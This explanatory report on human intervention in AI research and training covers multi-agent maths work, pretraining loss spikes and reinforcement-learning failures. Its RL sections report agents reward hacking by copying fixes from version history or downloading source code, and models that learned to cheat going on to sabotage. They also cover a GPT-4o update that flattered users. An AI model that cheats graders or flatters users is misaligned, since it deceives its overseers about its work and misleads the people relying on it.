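In September 2026, OpenAI used a very large number of agents to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The agents proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop a vortex that shrinks and accelerates until its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

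OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company divided agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a saved copy of the internet. It asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to disprove it. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, and it reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

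Work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents had shared the work equally, each would have written about 13 million tokens, or a hundred times what fits in a 128,000-token context window. No agent could have read more than a tiny part of the record. The project still succeeded, so a group of agents can make progress on a problem far too large for any one context window. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, solving the problem cost "millions of dollars".

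The credit controversy concerns Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on a closely related problem. OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour that it later connected to them. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models.

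Using many agents reverses the arithmetic of long tasks. When one agent has to get every step right, each extra step lowers the chance of success. When many agents try independently and only one has to succeed, each extra agent raises it. If one attempt has a chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *m* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

With *q* at one in a thousand and 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99%. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so their attempts weren't independent, but the calculation shows how a system can succeed despite a huge number of failed attempts.

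It can do so only if someone can pick out the successes. In this example, about ten of the 10,000 answers would be correct, and they would be almost worthless without a way to check them. A computer can check a proof even if the proof was extremely hard to find. A new training recipe has no such check, so if ten thousand agents each proposed one, nobody would have an inexpensive and reliable way to choose among them.

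People also made important decisions during the project. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After about 100 agents solved a related problem, the unforced Euler equations, in about 50 hours, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they switched the agents to a newer version of the model and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's most useful insights with the others. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

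## Why do people step in during pretraining?

Pretraining takes a long time, but unlike research, it repeats a single operation, called a step, hundreds of thousands of times. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and calculate the gradient, which is how each weight should change to make the predictions slightly better. They then combine their results and update the weights. Ordinary software does all of this, and nobody would have to intervene if nothing went wrong.

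People step in because machines break, code has bugs, training becomes unstable, or the data is worse than expected. They also make changes unrelated to faults, such as switching to a different mixture of data.

### Broken machines

Most large runs synchronize all their chips, so one failed chip stops the rest. The failure is easy to notice because training halts or hangs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open model with 65 billion weights on 480 chips, where hardware problems came up almost every week. The team kept four spare machines, with 32 more chips in total. When a machine failed, they swapped in a spare and relaunched the run from the latest checkpoint.

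Meta had more trouble training OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 chips. Over two months, according to *OPT* (2022), hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. For each manual restart, the team paused training and ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines. They estimated that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times.

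Much of this manual work needed little skill. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand because their training software couldn't recover automatically. The engineers behind Salamandra, a family of open models from Barcelona, had to queue a new job after every error. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that the cluster's scheduling software can easily be set up to do much of this itself.

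By 2024 Meta had automated nearly all of it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in the pretraining of a 405-billion-weight model on up to 16,384 chips. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions, but only three needed significant manual work. The average time between interruptions was

$$\frac{54 \times 24}{419} \approx 3.1 \text{ hours}$$

Multiplying by the number of chips gives about 50,700 chip-hours per interruption, or nearly six years of work by a single chip. Each chip was therefore quite reliable. OPT's roughly 105 restarts amount to about one for every year and a half of work by a single chip, although the two teams may have counted differently.

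Leading models now train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. At Llama 3's rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour:

$$\frac{50{,}700}{100{,}000} \approx 0.5 \text{ hours}$$

This is a rough guide, because newer chips may fail more or less often, and some of Meta's interruptions were software bugs, which don't become more frequent as chips are added. But it shows why automatic restarts wouldn't be enough by themselves. If a run loses 15 minutes to each interruption, including the restart and the steps it has to repeat, it loses about 8% of its time when interruptions come every three hours and half when they come every half hour.

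Large runs therefore need frequent checkpoints, quick restarts, or a design that lets the other machines keep training if one fails. Restarting can be slow. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of large industrial training jobs, describes how a job must wait for a scheduler, get its machines, load its software and set up its environment before training can begin.

If 3 in every 419 interruptions needed significant manual work, as they did at Meta, engineers on a run with 100,000 chips would still have to step in about every three days.

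### Faults that leave the run going

A chip can get a calculation wrong without reporting an error. Because the chips combine their results at every step, one chip's bad numbers can affect all the weights. The loss may jump, drift, or look normal.

Google wrote in its report on the first Gemini models (2023) that errors of this kind might affect training every week or two. Its engineers looked for them by testing idle machines and by having the system repeat calculations exactly, since a healthy chip should give the same answer twice. The remedy is to remove the faulty machine and return to a checkpoint from before the error, which requires knowing when it began. Meta attributed only six of the 419 interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent errors, but that count can't include any that nobody detected.

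Software bugs can be just as hard to notice. If Hugging Face's engineers had looked only at SmolLM3's loss, they might have finished the run without noticing the bug in its starting weights. Developers can catch many bugs before the run. Salamandra's engineers had dealt with software bugs in preliminary tests, so most of their interruptions came from hardware.

Poor data is also hard to spot from the loss. Repetitive text even lowers the loss, because it is easy to predict. Leaked test questions, like those in Marin's data, make a model's test score overstate its ability. Someone has to suspect the data, check it, and decide whether the problem is serious enough to repeat part of the run.

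### What counts as a loss spike

Loss spikes are the best-known reason for stepping in, but most of them are small. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi has published unusually detailed records of them. *K2-V2* (2025) covers one of its open models and *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers the six that followed. (They are unrelated to Kimi K2, a Chinese model discussed below.) Both use the same measure of how abnormal the loss is at step *t*:

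$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}_t}$$

*y* is the current loss and *m* is its median over a recent stretch covering 1% of the whole training run. MAD is the median distance between the loss and *m* over that stretch, so it measures how much the loss normally fluctuates. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A spike begins when *z* exceeds 5 and ends when *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps.

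In one example, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion weights, jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. That was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, yet training continued unaffected. In another example, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run was restarted from a point more than 2,000 steps before the spike began, and it passed through the same stretch without trouble.

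Short spikes often need no response. *BioMatrix* (2026), which continued the pretraining of language models on biological data, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful damage. *COPUS* (2026) describes recent practice as leaving narrow spikes alone and rolling back training only for wide ones. K2-V2's team rolled back training for wide spikes because it had sometimes seen them hurt the model's performance on later tests.

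Software can make that choice in routine cases. For the largest K2-Horizon model, a monitor checked the last 35 minutes of losses every half hour. It restarted the run from a checkpoint if ten consecutive steps all had losses above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. If the losses met only a looser test, it notified the engineers without restarting the run. Watching for earlier signs wouldn't have helped much, because the size of the gradient showed no clear sign of a spike until the last ten steps before it.

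### Why spikes happen

The loss spiked about 20 times while Google trained PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights. According to *COPUS*, Google's engineers went back each time to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. They skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches each time, according to PaLM's own report.

Skipping the data prevented the spikes, but the same batches didn't cause spikes when Google's researchers trained on them from a different checkpoint. This means a batch can cause a spike at one point in training and do no harm at another. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) builds on this result by separating the immediate trigger of a spike from the underlying instability that makes a model vulnerable to one.

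The K2-Horizon records support this. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights trained on the same batches in the same order, but the smaller one had nearly five times as many spikes:

| K2-Horizon model | Steps | Spikes, including those on discarded stretches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | 600,000 | 67 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 226 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 509 | 43 |
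| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 105 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 33 | 5 |
| 375 billion | 450,000 | 376 | 40 |

If the data alone caused spikes, those two models should have had them at about the same points and in similar numbers. The table also shows that trouble is hard to predict. The 3.7-billion and 7-billion models had almost the same recipe, but one needed a single rollback (any return to a checkpoint that undid more than 250 steps) and the other needed 43.

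One possible cause is that the updates are too large. Picture the loss as a valley with curvature *c*, where the training algorithm is a distance *x* from the bottom and the learning rate is *η*. A simple update moves it to

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta c)\,x$$

If *ηc* is below 2, each update shrinks the distance to the bottom. If it is above 2, each update overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side, so the loss rises sharply. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a two-weight model. At a learning rate of 0.95, the limit on curvature is 2/0.95, or about 2.11. When the weights start somewhere steeper, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit. A spike can therefore end without anyone stepping in if it moves the weights to a flatter region.

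Lowering the learning rate can stop a loss spike because training can then tolerate higher curvature. When OPT-175B's loss diverged, Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also reduced the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training, and briefly tried a different training algorithm before returning to the original.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes chemistry models whose loss never recovered after a spike. A much lower learning rate prevented the spikes but slowed training and led to a higher final loss. The researchers instead changed the network's design and a setting that controls how quickly old gradients lose influence on training updates. They had to run comparisons to choose between these remedies.

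Nobody knows whether the spikes in large runs mostly come from this overshooting, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists the question as open. Other proposed causes include the training algorithm's behaviour at large scale and a model's attention narrowing to very few words. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* also describes slow "time-bomb" spikes, which appear only after long training, even in designs that largely prevent fast ones. A long stretch without spikes is therefore weak evidence that a run is safe, and a test on a short run may miss the problem.

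### How Kimi K2 avoided spikes

Some developers have built the repair into training. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot reported that it had trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens without one loss spike. *Kimi K2* (2025) attributes this to a rule called QK-Clip.

The rule acts on attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on the others. A model has many attention heads, which do this in parallel. Each head multiplies the model's internal description of every token by one table of weights, *W_q*, to get a query, and by another, *W_k*, to get a key. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score, called a logit, that determines how strongly the first token draws on the second.

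If the weights in these tables grow, the logits can grow without limit. Moonshot saw this happen in a smaller model with 53 billion weights, where the largest logits soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. Moonshot used a training algorithm called Muon. Models trained with Muon learn more from each token than models trained with AdamW, the common alternative, but their logits are more prone to this growth.

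QK-Clip finds the largest logit in each head *h* during a step:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \max_{i,j}\, (q_i \cdot k_j)$$

Here *q* and *k* are the queries and keys, *i* and *j* are tokens in the same piece of text, and *d* is the length of each query. If *S* is above a threshold *τ*, the rule shrinks the weights after the normal update:

$$\gamma_h = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S_h}\right), \qquad W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\, W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\, W_k$$

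Moonshot set the threshold at 100. If the largest logit in a head is 400, *γ* is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the rule halves every number in both tables. Each query and key is then half as large and their product a quarter as large, so the same text would now give a largest logit of 100. If the largest logit is 100 or less, *γ* is 1 and the rule changes nothing.

Kimi K2 uses a slightly different version because its attention heads share part of their keys, and shrinking that part would also affect heads that were working normally. Moonshot left the shared part unchanged and scaled the matching part of the query by *γ* instead of its square root, which has the same effect on the product.

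The rule was active only for the first 70,000 steps, about 30% of the run, after which the largest logits fell below 100. During those steps, 12.7% of Kimi K2's heads, or roughly 500 of 3,904, went over the threshold at least once. Nobody had to adjust the threshold during training.

To test whether the rule did any harm, Moonshot also trained two small models, one with QK-Clip at a stricter threshold of 30 and one without it. Their losses were almost the same. The rule adds little computation. In tests on three small models, *Musec* (2026) found Moonshot's algorithm consistently the slowest of the Muon variants, but only by a few percent.

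The evidence that QK-Clip prevented spikes in Kimi K2 is good but indirect, because Moonshot didn't train a second trillion-weight model without QK-Clip to see how many spikes would occur. The rule also doesn't address every cause of instability. But once people had diagnosed the problem and designed the rule, it did automatically what engineers might otherwise have had to do by hand.

Marin's team finally ended the spikes in its 32-billion-weight model by normalising the queries and keys, which also limits the size of the logits. The team had to change the network in the middle of a run, whereas Moonshot had found the problem in a smaller model first. Moonshot couldn't use the same method because Kimi K2's form of attention never computes the full keys when the finished model runs.

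### Repairs in 2026

Loss spikes remained a problem after Kimi K2. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes notable instability during training. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped for a while, but the spikes kept returning.

V4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's researchers traced the spikes to extreme values in these layers and found that the router seemed to make them worse. They stopped this by having the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. This makes training about 20% slower, so software turns it on only after detecting a spike. The software rewinds the run a short way, trains in the slower mode for a while, and then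 returns to normal. DeepSeek also capped certain values inside the experts.

DeepSeek's researchers don't fully understand why these methods work. People had to find the pattern and invent the remedies, but software could then apply them whenever a spike appeared, so later spikes of the same kind needed much less human attention than the first.

Other recent runs were smoother. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single spike during the pretraining of the model it is named after, another mixture-of-experts model from China. The model's developers had built a system that continuously recorded the state of the training algorithm and the experts, and they used these records to prevent recurring problems. A smooth loss curve can therefore be the result of a lot of human work.

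The largest K2-Horizon model shows where simple automation gets stuck. After about 199,550 steps, its loss jumped twentyfold to about 18. The run restarted from a checkpoint at step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Six of ten attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within a few steps. The run got past this point only after it restarted from step 196,000.

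The run then began failing at a later point, around step 200,520. It resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got past that point only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team had deliberately set no limit on these repeats. Repeated failure at one step was the signal for an engineer to inspect the run and decide how far to roll it back.

Much of that decision could follow a rule, such as going back twice as far after every five failed attempts. DeepSeek's system already changes how the model trains after a spike instead of only repeating the same steps. When no rollback helps, engineers would still have to find out why, as DeepSeek's researchers did.

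### Changes that nobody makes in an emergency

Developers also change a run on purpose, and they plan many of these changes before it starts. Kimi K2's learning rate rose during the first 500 steps, stayed constant for 10 trillion tokens, and then fell to a tenth of its value over the next 5.5 trillion. In DeepSeek-V4's more elaborate schedule, the batches grew, the learning rate rose and later fell, and the stretches of text lengthened in stages from about 4,000 tokens to a million. Partway through, the model also switched to a form of attention that needs less computation.

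Software can carry out such a schedule without anyone present, but people choose the schedule, usually based on experiments with smaller models. Counting each scheduled change as an intervention would make even a run that nobody touched look heavily supervised.

Changing the data mixture can involve more judgement. After 210,000 steps, the K2-Horizon team switched its largest model to a mixture with a higher share of web text and replaced some of the source code with examples of reasoning about code. It also discarded the training algorithm's record of past gradients and gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps.

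The average loss rose from 0.88 at the end of the old mixture to 1.10 at the start of the new one, and it was still 0.98 at the end of pretraining. It rose because the new text was harder to predict, not because the model had got worse, so losses on the two mixtures can't be compared. Anyone who looked only at the loss would have thought the change had failed, and the spike monitor's threshold of 0.97 would have been below the normal loss. Because the monitor uses fixed values, the team has to reset them whenever the usual loss changes.

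### Is the adjustment constant?

OPT-175B's training comes close to what the sceptics describe. Hardware failures alone led to a manual restart about every other day, and the team also changed the learning rate and other settings during the run. Llama 3 used more than 16 times as many chips, but its interruptions needed significant manual work only three times, or about once every 18 days. That count leaves out any changes to the data or settings, so people made more decisions than it shows. Even so, within two years software was routinely handling most of the work that had kept OPT's engineers busy.

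Recent runs are more accurately described as constantly monitored, with occasional human intervention. *K2-Horizon* similarly treats automatic restarts as routine and reserves "intervention" for deliberate human changes to a run's settings, data or code. Its largest model's 40 rollbacks may overstate how often engineers stepped in, because the count includes every long rewind, whether a person or the monitor started it. Training also became steadier in the final stages, when the model learned to handle longer texts, with 30 restarts but only three rollbacks.

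People may have to stay available throughout a training run even if they only step in occasionally. The 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model needed 43 rollbacks, which nobody could have predicted, so someone had to be on call the whole time. Whether this has to be a human depends on how well AI agents can watch a run and diagnose its faults.

All this evidence comes from developers that chose to publish it, and they may not be typical. Few release a daily logbook as Meta did for OPT-175B, and a report that emphasises a smooth loss curve may leave out failed attempts before the final run. The companies with the strongest models disclose much less. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, data and training method from its 2023 report on GPT-4, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes full training logs for its leading models.

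These companies' runs could have fewer problems than the public ones, because the companies have more experience and can afford more tests beforehand. They could also have more, because the companies use more chips and try new designs at a scale where nobody has tested them. Outsiders can't tell which from the finished models, since a run that needed many interventions can still produce an excellent model.

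## Why does reinforcement learning need adjusting while it runs?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts, whereas the text used in pretraining stays the same whatever the model does. A fault in the grader, the tasks or the software changes the model, which changes the attempts it learns from next. The effects of a small fault can therefore grow, sometimes while the score is still rising.

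### One update, step by step

Suppose a model is learning to fix bugs. The software gives it a program with a failing test and has it try several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A grader scores each attempt, in this case 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. The software then compares each score with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

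Here *r_i* is the score of attempt *i*, std(*r*) is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, *A_i*, is the attempt's advantage. Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If one of four attempts passes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43:

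| Attempt | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Second, third and fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If two had passed, each would have had an advantage of 1, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. This method, called GRPO, comes from DeepSeek, and many developers use variants of it.

If all the attempts pass, or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For a model that solves a task with probability *p*, the chance of this in a group of 16 attempts is

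$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems, or 768 attempts per update. If *p* is the model's chance of solving a problem, the probability that all 16 attempts get the same score is close to zero when *p* is 50%, about 19% when it is 90%, and 85% when it is 99% or 1%. Their final recipe drops any group whose attempts all got the same score, but only after the chips have used time generating them. As a model improves, more of its tasks become too easy, so a long run needs a supply of harder ones.

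### Attempts that grow too alike

Comparing attempts works only if they differ, and RL tends to make them more similar, because each update raises the probability of whatever worked before. Engineers track this with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.06, and nearly every attempt continues the same way.

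Jin, Gao and colleagues trained a maths model with 7 billion weights, and its entropy collapsed (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, 2025). Its accuracy rose sharply at first, then levelled off below that of a run in which they kept entropy near its starting value. Less varied training data made the collapse worse.

Part of the cause is a safety limit called clipping. The algorithm compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt:

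$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

When an attempt succeeds, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once *ρ*, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, exceeds an upper limit, usually 1.2. This keeps single updates from changing the model too much. But a token that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit, while one that starts at 1% can only rise to about 1.2%. The limit therefore mostly holds back unusual choices, which keep attempts different from each other.

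When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, entropy rose instead of collapsing. Loosening the lower limit by the same amount made the collapse worse, because unlikely tokens in failed attempts could then become even less likely.

Too much entropy is also harmful. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs in which a model's choices become so random that noise overwhelms the training signal, and finds that raising the upper clipping limit prevents collapse but not a later stall. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about RL on one or a few chips, Verma (2026) describes having both problems while training an agent to search for information. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. The fourth raised the clipping limit, but the swings came under control only in the fifth, which used a different kind of clipping.

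Software can do some of this balancing. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that adding an entropy term to the training objective improved test results. A term of fixed strength is hard to set, because a weak one does nothing and a strong one makes entropy shoot up. Jin and colleagues used a term whose strength adjusted automatically, with the model's entropy before training as the minimum. While entropy was below that minimum, the term's strength grew a little at every step. Once entropy was back above it, the term switched off and its stored strength shrank.

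Someone still has to choose the minimum entropy, and entropy is a poor guide to how good the model is. In Jin and colleagues' main training runs, scores on a programming benchmark tended to rise as entropy fell, but scores on most other benchmarks had little connection to entropy.

### Two programs that disagree about one model

RL usually divides the work between two programs. One generates attempts as fast as possible, and the other trains the model on them. Both load the same weights, so they should give every token the same probability, but their results differ slightly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a mixture-of-experts model, a difference that small can send a token to a different expert, which changes everything calculated afterwards.

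*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the generating program and the training program used the same weights but made different predictions. After "The problem states", the generating program's most likely next word was "that", while the training program gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break.

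Engineers can see the mismatch by splitting the probability ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train, new}}}{\pi_{\text{generate, old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{train, new}}}{\pi_{\text{train, old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{train, old}}}{\pi_{\text{generate, old}}}$$

The left factor in the product measures how far training has moved the model since it wrote the attempt. The right factor compares the two programs on identical weights, so it should be exactly 1, and any other value is mismatch. Ordinary clipping limits the movement but does little about the mismatch.

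To measure the damage from this mismatch, the researchers built a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. They trained a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model twice, once with this program and once with a standard one. The standard run improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The run with matching probabilities kept improving and reached 0.753. The runs differed only in the mismatch, so mismatch alone can ruin training.

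A run that trained a smaller model with GRPO failed less obviously. Its reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and fell to almost zero about a thousand steps later. During the early decline, the usual statistics for how far updates had moved the model looked much like those of the healthy run, so an engineer watching the reward fall would have had little sign of why.

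The textbook correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the mismatch factor. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the training program gives it 10%, that token's contribution is multiplied by 100. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such tokens occur in a trained mixture-of-experts model. The paper's upper bound on the error of the corrected update was more than twenty times the bound without correction.

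Developers therefore cap the factor or ignore tokens where it is extreme. A fixed cap mostly affects tokens the model was unsure about, because the same numerical disagreement changes their factor more. If a disagreement triples the odds against a token, the factor is 2.8 for a token with a probability of 10% and only 1.02 for one at 99%. Yu and colleagues' cap is tighter for confident tokens and looser for uncertain ones. It had the best average score of the methods they compared on three models, though only in mathematics. It also needed a safeguard against rounding error in the stored probabilities, without which average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

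In the experiments with the exact program, using a cap and discarding whole attempts that had too much mismatch came close to matching the exact run. Such a correction works without engineers once they have set it up, but they first have to work out that the fault is in the arithmetic and not in the reward, the data or the learning rate, which can each cause a similar fall in the score.

### How predictable is an RL run?

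Khatri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scaling up RL was still "more art than science". They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for a recipe whose results engineers could forecast, and fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R* is the share of held-out problems the model solves after *C* chip-hours, and *R₀* is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling *R* approaches, *C_mid* is the number of chip-hours needed to reach half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

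The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run, which trained an 8-billion-weight model, and closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The curves also showed which changes raise the ceiling and which only help training reach it sooner. Many popular adjustments mainly affected speed, but calculating the model's final layer more precisely in both programs, which reduces the mismatch between them, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

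A good forecast lets engineers abandon a poor recipe early, which is useful because some recipes that look better in short runs do worse in long ones. But some of the options Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 chip-hours, and the curve can't predict a collapse that hasn't begun. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable in coding and planning, which matter more for AI research. A forecast of the score also can't show whether the score measures the right thing.

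### Broken tasks and leaked answers

Each task an agent trains on needs an environment, which includes the files, the tools and the grader. Developers use thousands of these environments, many of them from public collections, and a lot of them have faults.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a system that trains groups of agents together, needed 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during training, even though its environments had been audited before the run. One public collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another left the real developers' repair in the project's version history, where an agent could look it up. Some tasks had no instructions, and in another collection 982 tasks lacked a program they needed.

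The audit missed faults partly because a leaked answer does no harm until a model finds it. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that some agents found answers during training by searching the version history for the correct repair, and others by downloading the original source code from the internet. This is reward hacking, as in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but here the model learns from it. If only one attempt in four passes, and it does so by copying the answer, that attempt gets the advantage of 1.73, and the update makes copying more likely.

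*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used agents to search for loopholes before training and then audited attempts throughout the run. When a grader confirmed that an attempt had cheated, the software set that attempt's score to zero and recalculated the group's advantages. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. That is a good result, but it could still mean up to 15 cheating attempts per update in a batch of 768, and the figure excludes undetected cheating.

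*Avalon-M1* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that learned to cheat in real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

People can't tell from rising scores whether any of this is happening. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Someone had to measure accuracy separately, notice the mismatch and find which part of the reward was causing it.

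### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Developers sometimes discover a bad reward only after they release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in RL, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

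A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make a model more flattering. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 0.82 to 0.74. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.74, and every update then pushes the model towards flattery.

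The model did well in automated tests and in a small user trial, but none of the tests that could have affected the launch decision measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

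Sceptics can fairly cite this as a case where people noticed a problem that the measurements didn't show. But people also overruled that judgement and chose the faulty reward. An agent that approved models purely on test results would have made the same mistake as OpenAI. The remedies OpenAI announced included adding a test for flattery, which software can run, and giving more weight to testers' impressions, which software can't easily replace.

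### One score for hours of work

Even with a sound reward, long tasks are hard to learn from because the model may get only a single score at the end. Working out which steps deserve credit for the result is called credit assignment. GRPO skips this step and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent fails because of one bad decision on its third turn, the update discourages that decision and the dozens of good ones after it equally.

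Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reviews 69 papers on the problem. An easy maths problem takes a model about 500 tokens. On a hard competition, DeepSeek's R1 model averaged about 23,000. In one set-up for fixing real software bugs, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. For a batch the size of Khatri and colleagues', the totals would be:

| Task | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per update | Scores per update |
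|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maths problem | 500 | 384,000 | 768 |
| Competition maths problem | 23,000 | 18 million | 768 |
| Software bug | 131,000 | 101 million | 768 |

The software bugs cost 262 times as much per update as the easy problems and return the same number of scores.

Long attempts also slow training. The 8-billion-weight run took 7,400 updates. If each attempt took eight hours and every update had to wait for a fresh batch, the run would take almost seven years. Developers shorten the wait by letting training continue while slower attempts finish, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself. Khatri and colleagues got the best results by letting training run up to eight updates ahead. With that limit, eight-hour attempts would allow roughly one update an hour, and the run would still take ten months.

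Success may also be too rare to learn from. If an agent has a 93% chance of getting each of 64 turns right and can't repair its mistakes, it finishes the task about 1% of the time. In that case, 85% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Even when an agent succeeds, it takes many attempts to show which decision helped. Suppose an agent makes a certain choice in half of its attempts, and that choice raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. It takes about 100 attempts to distinguish this difference from chance (by two standard errors). If the choice matters only a quarter as much, raising success from 47.5% to 52.5%, it takes about 1,600. At 131,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 210 million tokens to evaluate a single decision. On a longer task, each decision usually matters less to the final result, so the number of tokens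 needed grows faster than the length of the task.

### Getting more information from each attempt

The most direct remedy is to go back to the moment of a decision, try an alternative and compare the results. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect if the software restores everything that could influence the outcome, including files, running programs and the model's hidden state. Restoring only the conversation text isn't enough. For example, if an agent restarts a server and a test then passes, nobody can tell from the text whether the restart helped or the server was already recovering.

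The comparison also takes a lot of computation. Testing one alternative at each of 64 turns, with 48 continuations for each option, would take more than 6,000 continuations. If these averaged half the length of a full attempt, analysing one attempt would use about 400 million tokens. Developers can avoid most of this computation by testing only a few turns that are likely to be important, if they can identify them.

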